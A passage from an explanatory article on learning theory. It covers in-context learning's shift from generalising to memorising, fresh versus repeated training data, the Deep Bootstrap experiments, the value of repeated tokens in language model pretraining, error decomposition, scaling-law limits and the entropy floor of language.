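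The Bayes-optimal predictor for the training tasks cannot do this. It gives zero probability to every task outside the permitted region, so at best it can choose the permitted task nearest to the right one. The transformers outperformed it on outside tasks because they had not converged to it. Those tasks are like input E in the five-input example, which the training distribution could never produce. Much of the transformers' success may come from the fact that one simple method solves every linear regression task, whatever its direction.

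Training on more tasks does not always help. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the error of a simplified transformer on new regression tasks. Adding training tasks lowers the error when the test tasks vary in much the same ways as the training tasks, but can raise it when the two sets are badly aligned, because the model adapts more closely to a pattern that the test tasks do not share.

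### Why the predictor with the worse training loss comes first

With a moderate number of tasks, transformers often learn to generalise and later lose the ability. This is puzzling at first sight. The memorising predictor has the lower training loss, so one might expect training to head straight for it. Wurgaft and colleagues explain the order as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat the network's behaviour as a weighted average of the two predictors, with weights that change during training:

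$$\log\frac{\text{weight of memorising}}{\text{weight of generalising}} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D) - C(D)$$

*N* is the number of training steps and *D* the number of tasks. ΔL is the memorising predictor's advantage in training loss, and *C* is a penalty for its greater complexity. The memorising predictor is more complex because it must store every training task, while the generalising one needs only a rule such as (*r* + 1)/(*r* + *b* + 2). To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data each predictor requires and measured the size of the resulting file.

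Early in training, *N* is small and the complexity penalty dominates, so the network generalises. The loss advantage counts for more as training continues, and eventually the network memorises. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the time at which the two weights are equal:

$$N^* = \left(\frac{C(D)}{\gamma\,\Delta L(D)}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

Adding tasks raises *C*, because there is more to store, and lowers ΔL, because a large collection of training urns approximates the wider distribution well. If α is 0.5, a change that doubles *C* and halves ΔL makes the network generalise for 16 times as long. The measured time did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

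With only three adjustable constants (α, γ and an exponent inside *C*), the formula closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training. In linear regression, it accounted for 97% of the variance on average. Its weak point is the complexity penalty, because the size of a compressed file may not reflect how hard a predictor is for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge this. They also assume the preference for simplicity, based on earlier work, rather than deriving it from how the network learns.

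Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They then found the parts of the network responsible for each strategy. To generalise, the network finds earlier occurrences of the current state and uses what followed them to predict the next one. To memorise, it condenses the whole sequence into a code that identifies the chain, and later layers use the code to retrieve that chain's probabilities.

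The outcome depends on where the number of chains falls relative to two thresholds. The generalising mechanism takes the same time to form however many chains there are, provided it forms at all. Below the lower threshold, the memorising mechanism forms first and the network never generalises fully. Between the two thresholds, the network generalises for a while and then memorises. This period of generalisation lengthens as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold, roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the remaining distance. Above the upper threshold, Gibson and colleagues expect the network to generalise indefinitely, because it cannot store the chains reliably enough to tell them apart.

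Turnbull and Simon show that a model can gain and lose generalisation without any such mechanisms. They applied kernel methods to the regression task of Raventós and colleagues. These methods use fixed features, so they cannot develop new internal parts during training. Instead, they learn the memorising predictor piece by piece, from simple terms to complicated ones. With 16 training tasks, the order as the amount of data grew was:

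1. The model learned the average of the training tasks.
2. It learned terms that multiply three quantities: an input from the prompt, its output, and the new input. These terms come close to ridge regression, and the error on new tasks reached its lowest point.
3. It learned higher-degree terms, which pull the answer towards the nearest training task. The error on new tasks rose, while the error on the training tasks kept falling.

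On this account, the generalising predictor is a simplified version of the memorising one, and a model that generalises has underfitted its training distribution. The higher-degree terms depend on how far the training tasks deviate from a normal distribution. When Turnbull and Simon removed these deviations without changing the number of tasks, transformers took much longer to memorise. Task diversity may therefore matter mainly because a large random set of tasks has fewer of them.

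It is still unclear whether a transformer trained on enough tasks would keep generalising indefinitely. Raventós and colleagues found that, above their threshold, longer training only brought the transformer closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found a slow drift towards memorising even with many tasks, and by their formula the transformer eventually memorises unless the two predictors give nearly the same answers. In the kernel theory, too, enough data always leads to memorisation. It is hard to tell a very slow drift from none in an experiment of finite length, and Gibson and colleagues extrapolated their upper threshold from shorter runs.

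The denoiser trained on −1 and +1 shows how underfitting can help. A learner that can fit only straight lines would learn the population optimum, *x*/(1 + σ²), because the line's slope depends only on the mean and variance of the training points, which happen to match the standard normal distribution's 0 and 1. A more flexible learner can go on to fit a step. At a noise level of 0.3, this cuts the training loss from 0.083 to 0.001 but raises the loss on fresh draws from 0.083 to 0.41. Optimising further on a fixed sample can therefore move a model away from the population optimum even as its training loss keeps falling.

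## Training on fresh data compared with reusing a fixed set

In one-pass training, a learner never sees the same example twice, so it has no fixed sample to overfit. This is the closest real process to learning from infinite data, and developers have trained many large language models with roughly a single pass over their text. Researchers can compare one-pass training with reusing a fixed set to test how much of what is true of learning from infinite data also applies to ordinary training.

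### Steps on the population loss

Each training step follows the gradient of the loss on a few examples. A fresh example is independent of the current parameters *w*, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\nabla_w\, \ell(f_w(x),y)\big] = \nabla_w\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(f_w(x),y)\big] = \nabla_w\, \text{population loss}$$

When each example is fresh, the training steps are noisy but on average follow the gradient of the population loss. This is no longer true on a second pass, because the parameters already depend on the examples. Averaged over a fixed sample, the steps follow the gradient of the training loss instead.

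Suppose a model outputs a single number *w*, the correct output is 0 or 2 with equal probability, and the loss is squared error. The population loss is lowest at *w* = 1. If *w* is 1.5, a fresh example gives a gradient of 3 or −1. The average gradient is 1, so updates move *w* down towards the optimum on average. If training instead reuses a fixed sample of one 0 and three 2s, the average gradient at 1.5 is zero and *w* stays there.

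Anyone can therefore run the infinite-data learner until they run out of fresh data. Five million images in batches of 128 last for about 39,000 steps. The run gives the learner's exact state at each of those steps but doesn't show where it would end up.

The noise in these steps seems to do little lasting harm. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers and the language model GPT-2-small on fresh data with small batches, which make the gradients noisier. When they switched to large batches partway through, the loss soon dropped and then followed the same course as in a run using large batches from the start, with at most a delay. When they reused a fixed set, batch size also affected where training ended, and small batches often reached a lower loss on new data.

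### The Deep Bootstrap experiments

In 2020, Nakkiran and colleagues used this comparison to study image classifiers. The traditional analysis splits test error into training error plus the gap between the two, which explains nothing about a network with zero training error. Their Deep Bootstrap framework compares two networks of the same design after the same number of steps:

$$\text{test error}_{\text{reused}} = \text{test error}_{\text{fresh}} + \big(\text{test error}_{\text{reused}} - \text{test error}_{\text{fresh}}\big)$$

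If the term in brackets is small, a network's performance after many passes over a small sample depends mainly on how fast it would learn from endless fresh data.

The main experiment needed millions of images like those in CIFAR-10, which has only 50,000 for training. Nakkiran and colleagues generated six million with a diffusion model and labelled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate on the real data. They trained one network on 50,000 of these images for 100 epochs and an identical network on five million for one epoch. For both, they measured soft-error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

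The two networks ended with very similar soft-error on new images, although one had seen 100 times as many different images. In another test, with 500 randomly chosen network designs ranging from 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the two results were often within 3% of each other. A second task, telling hunting dogs from birds, used real photographs. There were too few photographs for a true one-pass run, so the comparison was between training on 10,000 images for 120 epochs and training on 155,000 for fewer than eight.

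Training stopped for both networks when the one reusing data reached 1% training error. Without this rule the comparison would fail, because a network that has fitted its sample has almost no training error left to reduce, while the network on fresh data keeps improving. Larger samples brought the two networks closer together, but they helped mainly by delaying the stopping point. The results therefore support using the infinite-data learner as a guide to the stage of training before that point. They give no reason to think that a network trained on 50,000 images resembles the infinite-data optimum.

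In this framework, whatever makes a network design learn faster from fresh data might also explain why it generalises better from a fixed set. Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, with a fully connected one that could represent all the same functions and many more. Both fitted 50,000 images almost perfectly, but the convolutional network did much better on new ones. It also learned much faster from fresh data, where there is no fixed sample to fit.

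The two kinds of training do not always agree. The gap was larger with small samples and without data augmentation, which means randomly cropping or flipping the images. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed two cases with linear models, each with 1,000 input numbers, of which ten vary strongly and the rest weakly:

- The correct output is the first input number itself, and the sample has 20 examples. Fresh data does much better than reuse.
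- The correct output is only the sign of that number, and the sample has 100 examples. Fresh data does little better than reuse, even as the reused sample's training loss falls far below its test loss.

No linear function can reproduce a sign exactly. The best one has an average squared error of 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, so even unlimited data cannot reduce the error below that in the second case. The two cases also differ in sample size, so comparing them does not isolate the cause.

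Even where the soft-errors agreed, reusing the sample led to a much higher test loss than training on fresh data. This loss was log loss, which the networks were trained to minimize. As a network fits its sample, its parameters keep growing and the probabilities it assigns move towards 0 and 1, on new images as well as those it trained on. Suppose one model always gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, while another gives it 0.9999 on nine tenths of inputs and 0.0001 on the rest. Both have a soft-error of 0.10, but the first has a log loss of 0.11 nats and the second 0.92.

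Later work has found the same early agreement in other settings. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) reproduced it in kernel regression, where the training and test curves for a finite sample diverge from the infinite-data curve at the same time. In *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (2024), Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan derived a gap between training and test loss that grows gradually as a simplified network reuses its data. When Vyas and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on reused web text, its performance on new text at first matched that of the one-pass runs, then levelled off at a worse value. Models trained with large batches improved more per step on fresh data but levelled off sooner on reused data, so better results on fresh data did not always carry over to reused data.

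### Noisy labels and the sampler effect

In the Deep Bootstrap experiments, a classifier labeled the generated images, so each image had exactly one correct label and there was almost no irreducible loss. Noisy labels can make training on fresh data and reusing a fixed set produce different results, even when soft-error does not show the difference.

Suppose the label for a certain kind of input is "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. The Bayes-optimal classifier always answers "yes" and errs 30% of the time. A network that interpolates has fitted the "no" labels too, and on new inputs of this kind it tends to answer "no" 30% of the time, as if it drew each answer at random from the true distribution. Such a sampler errs 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), by the same arithmetic as for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

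Suppose the infinite-data network has learned the true probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3. Its soft-error is 0.3 when the label is "yes" and 0.7 when it is "no", which also averages 0.42. The table compares it with an interpolating network that gives each of its answers a probability of 0.9999.

| Measure on new inputs | Infinite-data network | Interpolating network |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 30% | 42% |
| Soft-error | 42% | 42% |
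| Log loss | 0.61 nats | 3.87 nats |

Nakkiran and colleagues chose soft-error partly because they wanted a gap that would shrink to zero as networks and samples grew. Under noisy labels, the gap in ordinary error does not shrink to zero. In their experiments, the gap in ordinary error was also often fairly small, though less consistently than the gap in soft-error.

The evidence that networks behave like samplers comes from Nakkiran and Bansal's *Distributional Generalization* (2020). They sorted the CIFAR-10 photographs into animals and objects, relabelled 30% of the training cats as objects, and trained a network until it fitted every label. On new photographs, the network called about 30% of cats objects and made few extra mistakes on other animals, although its only labels were "animal" and "object". The Bayes-optimal classifier would have called every cat an animal.

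In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal relabelled a varying share of one class as a second class. The Bayes-optimal classifier would switch all its answers for that class once the share passed one half, but the network's rate of wrong answers rose roughly in line with the share of wrong labels. Decision trees and kernel methods behaved similarly, and Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of the result for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

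The effect depends on the network fitting the noisy labels and being able to recognise the group that has them. It did not appear when Nakkiran and Bansal stopped training early, or when they used a simpler network that could not reliably tell cats from dogs. They do not expect interpolating networks to approach the Bayes-optimal classifier, even if the data and the networks both grow together without limit. One-pass training largely avoids the problem because the network never returns to a mislabelled example to fit it.

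### What a second reading of the same text is worth

For language models, the practical question is how much is lost by repeating text when fresh text runs out. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters. They summarised the results by the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. For *U* unique tokens and *K* epochs, it is

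$$\text{effective data} = U + U R^*\big(1 - e^{-(K-1)/R^*}\big), \qquad R^* \approx 15$$

| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of *U* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 44 | 15.1 |
| no limit | 16 |

The first few repeats of a training set are almost as good as fresh text. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained four times on 44 billion tokens finished with a validation loss only 0.5% higher than one trained once on 178 billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues note that this fits the Deep Bootstrap results.

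The formula fails for heavy repetition because it implies that more epochs can never make a model worse, yet the models trained for 44 epochs got worse partway through. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports the same reversal in pretraining and fine-tuning. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) therefore adds a penalty for overfitting, which grows with the size of the model relative to the amount of unique data.

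A more direct measurement came in September 2026. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, compared each model that repeated its text with one of the same size that trained for the same number of steps on fresh text. For a model with *P* parameters, the extra loss from repetition was close to

$$0.0203 \times z^{1.07} \text{ bits per byte}, \qquad z = \frac{(K-1)\,P}{U}$$

For a model with 100 million parameters trained for four epochs on 500 million unique tokens, *z* is 0.6 and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. For a model three times as large trained on the same text, the extra loss is about 0.038.

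This helps reconcile earlier studies, some of which found repetition nearly harmless and others harmful, especially to large models. When Chai and Xiong gave every model the same billion tokens, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When they increased the unique text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed near four on web text. A second epoch was worth 87% to 102% as much as fresh text in all the main experiments. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after four or five epochs in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

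The order of the repeats also matters. Chai and Xiong trained on each portion of the text several times in a row before moving on, instead of repeating the whole text. This raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte and nearly removed the gap between the loss on text the model had seen and text it had not. A small gap between training and test loss is therefore poor evidence that a model resembles the infinite-data learner, because both losses can be high.

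These figures come from models trained without weight decay, the usual penalty on large parameters, and weight decay makes repeating data less harmful. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* that hiding random parts of the text during training is worth as much as 1.3 times the unique data. The number of useful epochs therefore depends partly on the training method.

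### How the useful number of passes grows with the data

In the formula of Muennighoff and colleagues, training for *K* epochs is equivalent to one pass over a fixed multiple of the data, whatever the dataset's size. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) showed in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* that the multiple depends on the size of the dataset. They define the effective reuse rate *E*(*K*, *U*) as the factor by which a dataset of size *U* would have to grow for one pass over it to match *K* passes over the original. The single pass and the repeated passes each use their own best constant learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

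For linear regression in which every input direction varies by at least some minimum amount, they proved that

$$E(K,U) \approx \begin{cases} K & \text{if } K \text{ is much smaller than } \ln U \\ c\,\ln U & \text{if } K \text{ is much larger than } \ln U \end{cases}$$

The constant *c* depends on how unequally the directions vary. If they all vary equally, *c* is one quarter, so training on a billion examples, however often they are repeated, is at most as useful as training on about 5.2 billion fresh ones.

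The limit exists because a finite sample contains only so much information about the true parameters. Early on, extra passes help the model extract more of this information. Once the remaining error comes from noise in the sample, further passes don't reduce it.

Yan and colleagues also studied inputs that follow a Zipf distribution and have noiseless labels. In this case, the limit on reuse grows as a power of the dataset size. The exponent was about 2/7 in one simulation, so a dataset ten times as large could support nearly twice the reuse rate.

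They checked the pattern by training a language model with 300 million parameters for 100 epochs on 0.2 to 2 billion tokens. To measure when repetition stops being worthwhile, they found the number of epochs at which the reuse rate had fallen to three quarters of *K*. This number was about 5.2 for a billion tokens and grew in proportion to the logarithm of the dataset size. The growth agrees with Chai and Xiong's result, since more unique text for a model of fixed size lowers *z*. Its exact form is less certain, because the logarithm in the regression theorem comes from keeping the learning rate constant. If the learning rate falls during training, as it usually does, the reuse rate in that theory stays below a fixed limit.

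### When several passes beat one

Fresh data is at least as good as repeated data in nearly all these comparisons, but the one-pass learner gets more data in them. If both learners have the same examples, a single pass can leave much of the information in those examples unused.

Lin, Wu and Bartlett (2025), in *Improved Scaling Laws in Linear Regression via Data Reuse*, calculated how much. In their model, the variance of the *i*th feature is proportional to *i*<sup>−*a*</sup>, and its contribution to the correct output is proportional to *i*<sup>−*b*</sup>. If *a* is greater than *b*, and *b* is greater than 1, some weakly varying features matter a good deal, and gradient descent learns these slowly. For a large enough model and *n* examples, the excess loss is roughly

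$$\text{one pass: } n^{-(b-1)/a} \qquad\qquad \text{best number of passes: } n^{-(b-1)/b}$$

Suppose *a* is 3, *b* is 2 and there are a million examples. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, one pass leaves an excess loss of 0.01, and about 1,000 passes reduce it to 0.001. The one-pass learner takes unbiased steps on the population loss but runs out of steps before it has learned the weak features.

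Reusing data can also help in nonlinear problems. *Full-Batch Gradient Descent Outperforms One-Pass SGD* (Kovačević, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the label depends on a single hidden direction among *d* dimensions. If the label is the squared position along that direction, with large values capped, a learner that uses the whole sample at every step can find the direction from about *d* examples, while a one-pass learner needs about *d* log *d*. Without the cap, reusing the data gives no such advantage under the same loss, because a few extreme examples dominate the gradient.

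Muennighoff and colleagues found that reusing data also greatly helps language models. With only 100 million unique tokens, they cut the loss by more than half compared with the best single-epoch model. The best results took 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs, and about 7,000 times as much computation. Later studies have estimated how low the loss could go with unlimited computation on the same text.

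### Web text, duplicates and fine-tuning

If a language model trains on web text in a single pass and no passage repeats, its training run is identical to the first part of an infinite-data run, so the gap in the Deep Bootstrap framework is zero by definition. The loss on each new batch, measured before the model trains on it, is also an unbiased estimate of the population loss. In this respect, the model is much closer to the infinite-data learner than a classifier trained for 100 epochs is.

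A model trained in one pass over fresh data is equivalent to a model with unlimited data stopped after the same number of steps, and it may be far from the optimum. Lin and colleagues' example shows that one-pass training can leave much of what the data contains unlearned. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, a small real case, Kocur (2026) trained language models for two passes over 6.7 billion tokens of Polish text from 1800 to 1918. The second pass still helped, but making the models larger helped about twice as much.

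A model that reads a collection once may still read some passages several times. Some repetition is part of the distribution, since a common phrase will appear often in any fair sample. Copies of the same document, however, add training steps without adding independent draws. Kocur removed near-identical documents, which made up only 0.2% of the Polish collection. It then checked the 2,944 documents it had set aside for evaluation and found that 180, or about 6%, shared at least half their content with the training text. Such overlap also makes the loss on held-out text lower than it would be on new text.

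Moderate duplication seems to raise the average loss on new text only slightly. Chai and Xiong trained models with half of their tokens coming from a repeated subset. When the subset appeared twice, this loss rose by at most 0.004 bits per byte. When it appeared eight times, the loss rose by about 0.03 in their smallest model and slightly less in the largest. These averages do not measure how much of the repeated text the models memorised.

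Fine-tuning moves a model further from the one-pass ideal, because it usually repeats a much smaller dataset. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Olmo 3's developers fine-tuned it for two epochs on more than two million examples, and DeepSeek-R1's developers used two to three epochs. The paper's main finding is that repeating examples with long chains of reasoning can work better than adding new ones.

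The speech-recognition study *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (2026) gives an idea of how quickly training on a small dataset turns into memorising. The median model with a language-model-style decoder made 90% of its total improvement in the first epoch and 99% by the third. One model, Whisper, continued to 20 epochs. Its training loss fell from 0.27 after the third epoch to 0.01 at the end, but its performance on new recordings improved little over that period.

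## Which quantity goes to infinity, and the lowest possible loss

A language model trained on a single pass through fresh text takes the right steps on average, but the numbers of steps and parameters are limited. Unlimited data would therefore remove only part of its excess loss. People who speak of perfect training usually combine three limits, each of which reduces a different part of the excess: infinite data, an infinitely large model, and optimisation that continues until no further improvement is possible.

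### Approximation, estimation and optimisation error

Let $f^*$ be the Bayes-optimal predictor and $f$ the model that training returns. Among the functions the model can represent, let $f_{\text{class}}$ have the lowest population loss and $f_{\text{sample}}$ the lowest training loss. With *L* for population loss, the excess loss is

$$L(f)-L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(f_{\text{class}})-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{L(f_{\text{sample}})-L(f_{\text{class}})}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f)-L(f_{\text{sample}})}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

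Léon Bottou and Olivier Bousquet introduced this three-way split in 2007 to study learning with limited computing time. Approximation error arises because the model cannot represent the best predictor, estimation error because the sample is finite, and optimisation error because training stops before it finds the best fit to the sample.

The heater with one fixed setting can have all three. The right setting is 0 on mild days and 10 on cold days, which make up a tenth of the year. The best fixed setting is 1, which has a population loss of 9 under squared error. If the training sample has 20 days and four are cold, the setting that fits it best is 2, which has a population loss of 10. If training starts at 10 and stops at 3, before reaching 2, the population loss is 13.

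| Limits taken | Setting | Population loss |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 13 |
| complete optimisation | 2 | 10 |
| complete optimisation, infinite data | 1 | 9 |
| both of these, and every function available | 0 or 10, depending on the weather | 0 |

The approximation error is 9, the estimation error 1 and the optimisation error 3. Infinite data alone would remove only the estimation error, so most of this heater's excess loss would remain.

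Optimisation error can also be negative. If training starts at 0 and stops at 1.5, the population loss is 9.25, lower than the 10 that complete optimisation would give. The same thing happens in diffusion models that generate good new images before they start to copy their training images.

A larger class of functions can raise the population loss, because it contains more functions that fit the sample by accident. Universally consistent methods control both errors by becoming more flexible only as the sample grows.

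### What each limit removes from a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one for language models in 2022:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, α = 0.34, *B* = 410.7 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token. People call the formula the Chinchilla law, after the team's 70-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

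In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed the data from a chart in the paper and found that the published constants fitted it poorly. Their fit gave *E* = 1.817, *A* = 482, α = 0.3478, *B* = 2,085 and β = 0.3658. The table applies both sets of constants to a model of Chinchilla's size.

| Limit | Original constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| none (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 1.94 | 1.97 |
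| infinite data | 1.77 | 1.90 |
| infinite parameters | 1.85 | 1.89 |
| both | 1.69 | 1.82 |

Infinite data removes about twice as much loss as infinite parameters under the original constants, but nearly the same amount under the corrected ones. The limits are also far off. Under the original constants, reducing the data term from 0.163 to 0.01 would take about 21,000 times as much text, or 30 quadrillion tokens.

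The terms correspond only loosely to the three errors. The parameter term resembles approximation error and the data term resembles estimation error, but the formula has no separate term for optimisation error. The models behind the formula read each token once, so more data also meant more training steps. "Infinite data" in this formula therefore includes unlimited training. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) separates the limits by giving one law each for data, parameters and computation, with the other two quantities infinite in each case.

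A toy model that Dębowski discusses shows how the data and parameter terms can arise. Each statement in an endless text picks a numbered fact and gives its value, yes or no, which never changes. The *k*th most common fact has a frequency proportional to *k*<sup>−*z*</sup>, with *z* above 1. A model that knows a fact predicts its value with certainty, and a model that doesn't loses 0.69 nats. The excess loss is therefore 0.69 times the combined frequency of the facts the model does not know. This frequency depends on the scarce resource:

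- If the model has unlimited room but has read only *t* statements, the unknown facts are those it has not seen. Their combined frequency falls roughly as *t*<sup>−(*z*−1)/*z*</sup>.
- If it has unlimited data but room for only *n* facts, it does best to store the *n* most common. The combined frequency of the rest falls roughly as *n*<sup>−(*z*−1)</sup>.

With *z* at 1.25, ten times as much text cuts the first kind of loss by 37%, and ten times as much room cuts the second by 44%. More text does not help once the model has no room left, and a larger model still can't learn facts that never appeared. The irreducible loss comes from the random choice of which fact comes next, which even a perfect predictor can't predict with certainty.

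Other formulas give different values for the same limits. Majumdar derives a law in which the excess loss is the larger of the two errors instead of their sum. If the errors were 0.083 for size and 0.163 for data, infinite parameters would not lower the loss, because the data error is larger. The Chinchilla form is a special case in which the two resources are in balance. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, object that the Chinchilla formula often fits worse than the alternatives and has little theoretical support. They prefer to fix the amount of data and fit a curve in model size alone, which gives each dataset its own limiting loss.

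### Unlimited computation on a fixed text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimated such limits for 200 million tokens of web text. The small dataset let them use far more computation per token than developers normally do.

With standard settings, extra computation eventually did harm. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many epochs. Making models ten times larger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Much stronger weight decay fixed this. The best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times the customary 0.1. The loss then fell steadily with model size, following

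$$3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

where *N* is in billions of parameters. At 1.4 billion the formula gives 3.47, so the largest model was already close to the estimated limit of 3.43. The curve has three fitted constants and rests on only four model sizes, but the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three random seeds.

Given unlimited computation, combining many models turned out to be better than training one infinitely large model. Kim and colleagues also trained several 300-million-parameter models that differed only in their random seeds, and averaged the models' log-probabilities for each next token. As the number of models in this group, or ensemble, grows to infinity, the estimated loss falls to 3.34, compared with 3.43 for a single infinitely large model. An ensemble of three was enough to get below 3.43. Choosing the settings to suit large ensembles lowered the estimated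 limit to 3.27, which means a 17% higher typical probability for the correct token than at 3.43. Those settings used more epochs and less weight decay, so each member overfitted more than the best single model did.

Averaging helps when the models make different mistakes. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally likely, and one model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 while another gives it 0.2. Each has an average loss of 0.92 nats. Averaging their log-probabilities and rescaling gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, which lowers the loss to 0.69 nats, the lowest possible. If both models gave "yes" a probability of 0.8, averaging would change nothing. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call the part of the excess loss that averaging removes visible, because it shows up as disagreement between the models, and the rest invisible. In the open-weight model families they studied, both parts shrank as models grew,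 but the invisible part shrank faster, so averaging should remove a growing share of the excess loss.

Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model to imitate an ensemble of eight models, a procedure called distillation. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage, and its loss was below 3.43, the estimated limit for infinitely large models. That figure is therefore the limit of one training method, not the lowest loss achievable from the 200 million tokens or from a model of finite size.

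Increasing both the number of models and their size did better still. Kim and colleagues estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match this combination, even with unlimited computation. So asking how well a perfect learner would do with a fixed text requires specifying the learner as well as the text.

*Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, October 2026) extended the work with 100 million tokens from another web collection. The earlier scaling formula with a penalty for overfitting implies that an infinitely large model trained for two epochs would have an infinite loss. With the settings used for that formula, the lowest loss was 3.35 nats at 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations, and more computation raised the loss.

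Baron and colleagues chose the learning rate and weight decay anew for each combination of model size, data and epochs. This lowered the loss to 3.27 with the same computation. With ten times as much, including some spent on ensembles, they reached a loss below 3.20. Their rule for the best weight decay is

$$\text{weight decay} \propto \frac{N^{0.398}\, R^{0.660}}{U^{0.870}}$$

where *R* is the number of epochs and *U* the number of unique tokens. Doubling the epochs raises the best weight decay by 58%, and doubling the unique text lowers it by 45%. For a fixed model and number of epochs, it approaches zero as the text becomes unlimited. A setting that is right for infinite data can therefore be badly wrong for a small dataset.

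### The entropy of language

For a language model, the irreducible loss, or floor, is the average uncertainty about the next token, given the tokens the model can see. Let *H*<sub>*n*</sub> be this average when the model can see the previous *n* tokens. More context cannot increase this average, so *H*<sub>*n*</sub> falls towards a limit, called the entropy rate, as *n* grows.

The urns from the in-context learning experiments are a case with an exact answer. Suppose each text is a series of draws from one urn, whose share of red balls is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

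| Earlier draws the predictor can see | Lowest possible loss per draw (nats) |
|---|---|
| none | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.54 |
| unlimited | 0.50 |

The urns are the same in every row. A predictor that can see only ten draws may be Bayes-optimal for its inputs and still have a higher loss than one that can see a thousand.

Nobody can compute *H*<sub>*n*</sub> for language by counting, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) instead used the losses of trained transformers to estimate how quickly *H*<sub>*n*</sub> approaches the entropy rate. The gap shrinks roughly as *n*<sup>−0.265</sup> on Wikipedia articles and *n*<sup>−0.325</sup> on short stories written by AI. If those trends continued, halving the gap would take about 14 times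 as much context for the articles and 8 times as much for the stories. A model's reported loss usually averages over positions with both short and long contexts, so the lowest possible loss also depends on the length of the test passages.

A model's loss on fresh text gives an upper bound on the lowest possible loss, and a better model lowers that bound, but neither the model's loss nor its own uncertainty gives a lower bound. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a model that ignores the context and always predicts each token's overall frequency. It is perfectly calibrated, and its average uncertainty equals its loss, even though a model that used the context could reach a lower loss. Researchers therefore have to estimate the lowest possible loss by extending a curve beyond the models they have measured.

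### How the curve determines the floor

The estimated lowest loss can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data. In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained 117 models on computer code and fitted two formulas to the same results. The Chinchilla formula gave a floor of 0.219. The Farseer law, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on model size, has a fitted limit of zero.

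Farseer fitted slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% compared with 1.03% for the Chinchilla formula. It also came closer on three larger test runs. For a model with 2.27 billion parameters and 341 billion training tokens, the Chinchilla formula predicted a loss of 0.262 and Farseer predicted 0.253, while the measured loss was 0.254. Yet for a model with 29 billion parameters and unlimited code to train on, the Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of about 0.22 and Farseer about 0.10.

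Luo and colleagues suggest that scaling may have no theoretical limit. But a lowest possible loss of exactly zero is implausible for code, because many different programs can meet the same specification. Farseer's better predictions are good evidence about models somewhat larger than those in the fit, but weak evidence about an infinitely large one.

In the scaling law that Jared Kaplan and colleagues proposed in 2020, the loss also falls to zero when both data and parameters are unlimited. Leaving out the floor distorts the rest of a fit. Suppose the true loss is 1 + *N*<sup>−0.5</sup>, which falls from 2 at *N* = 1 to 1.1 at *N* = 100. A power law without a floor that passes through both points has an exponent of 0.13 instead of 0.5. Barkeshli and colleagues found in their experiments that leaving out the floor could make exponents look less than half their true size.

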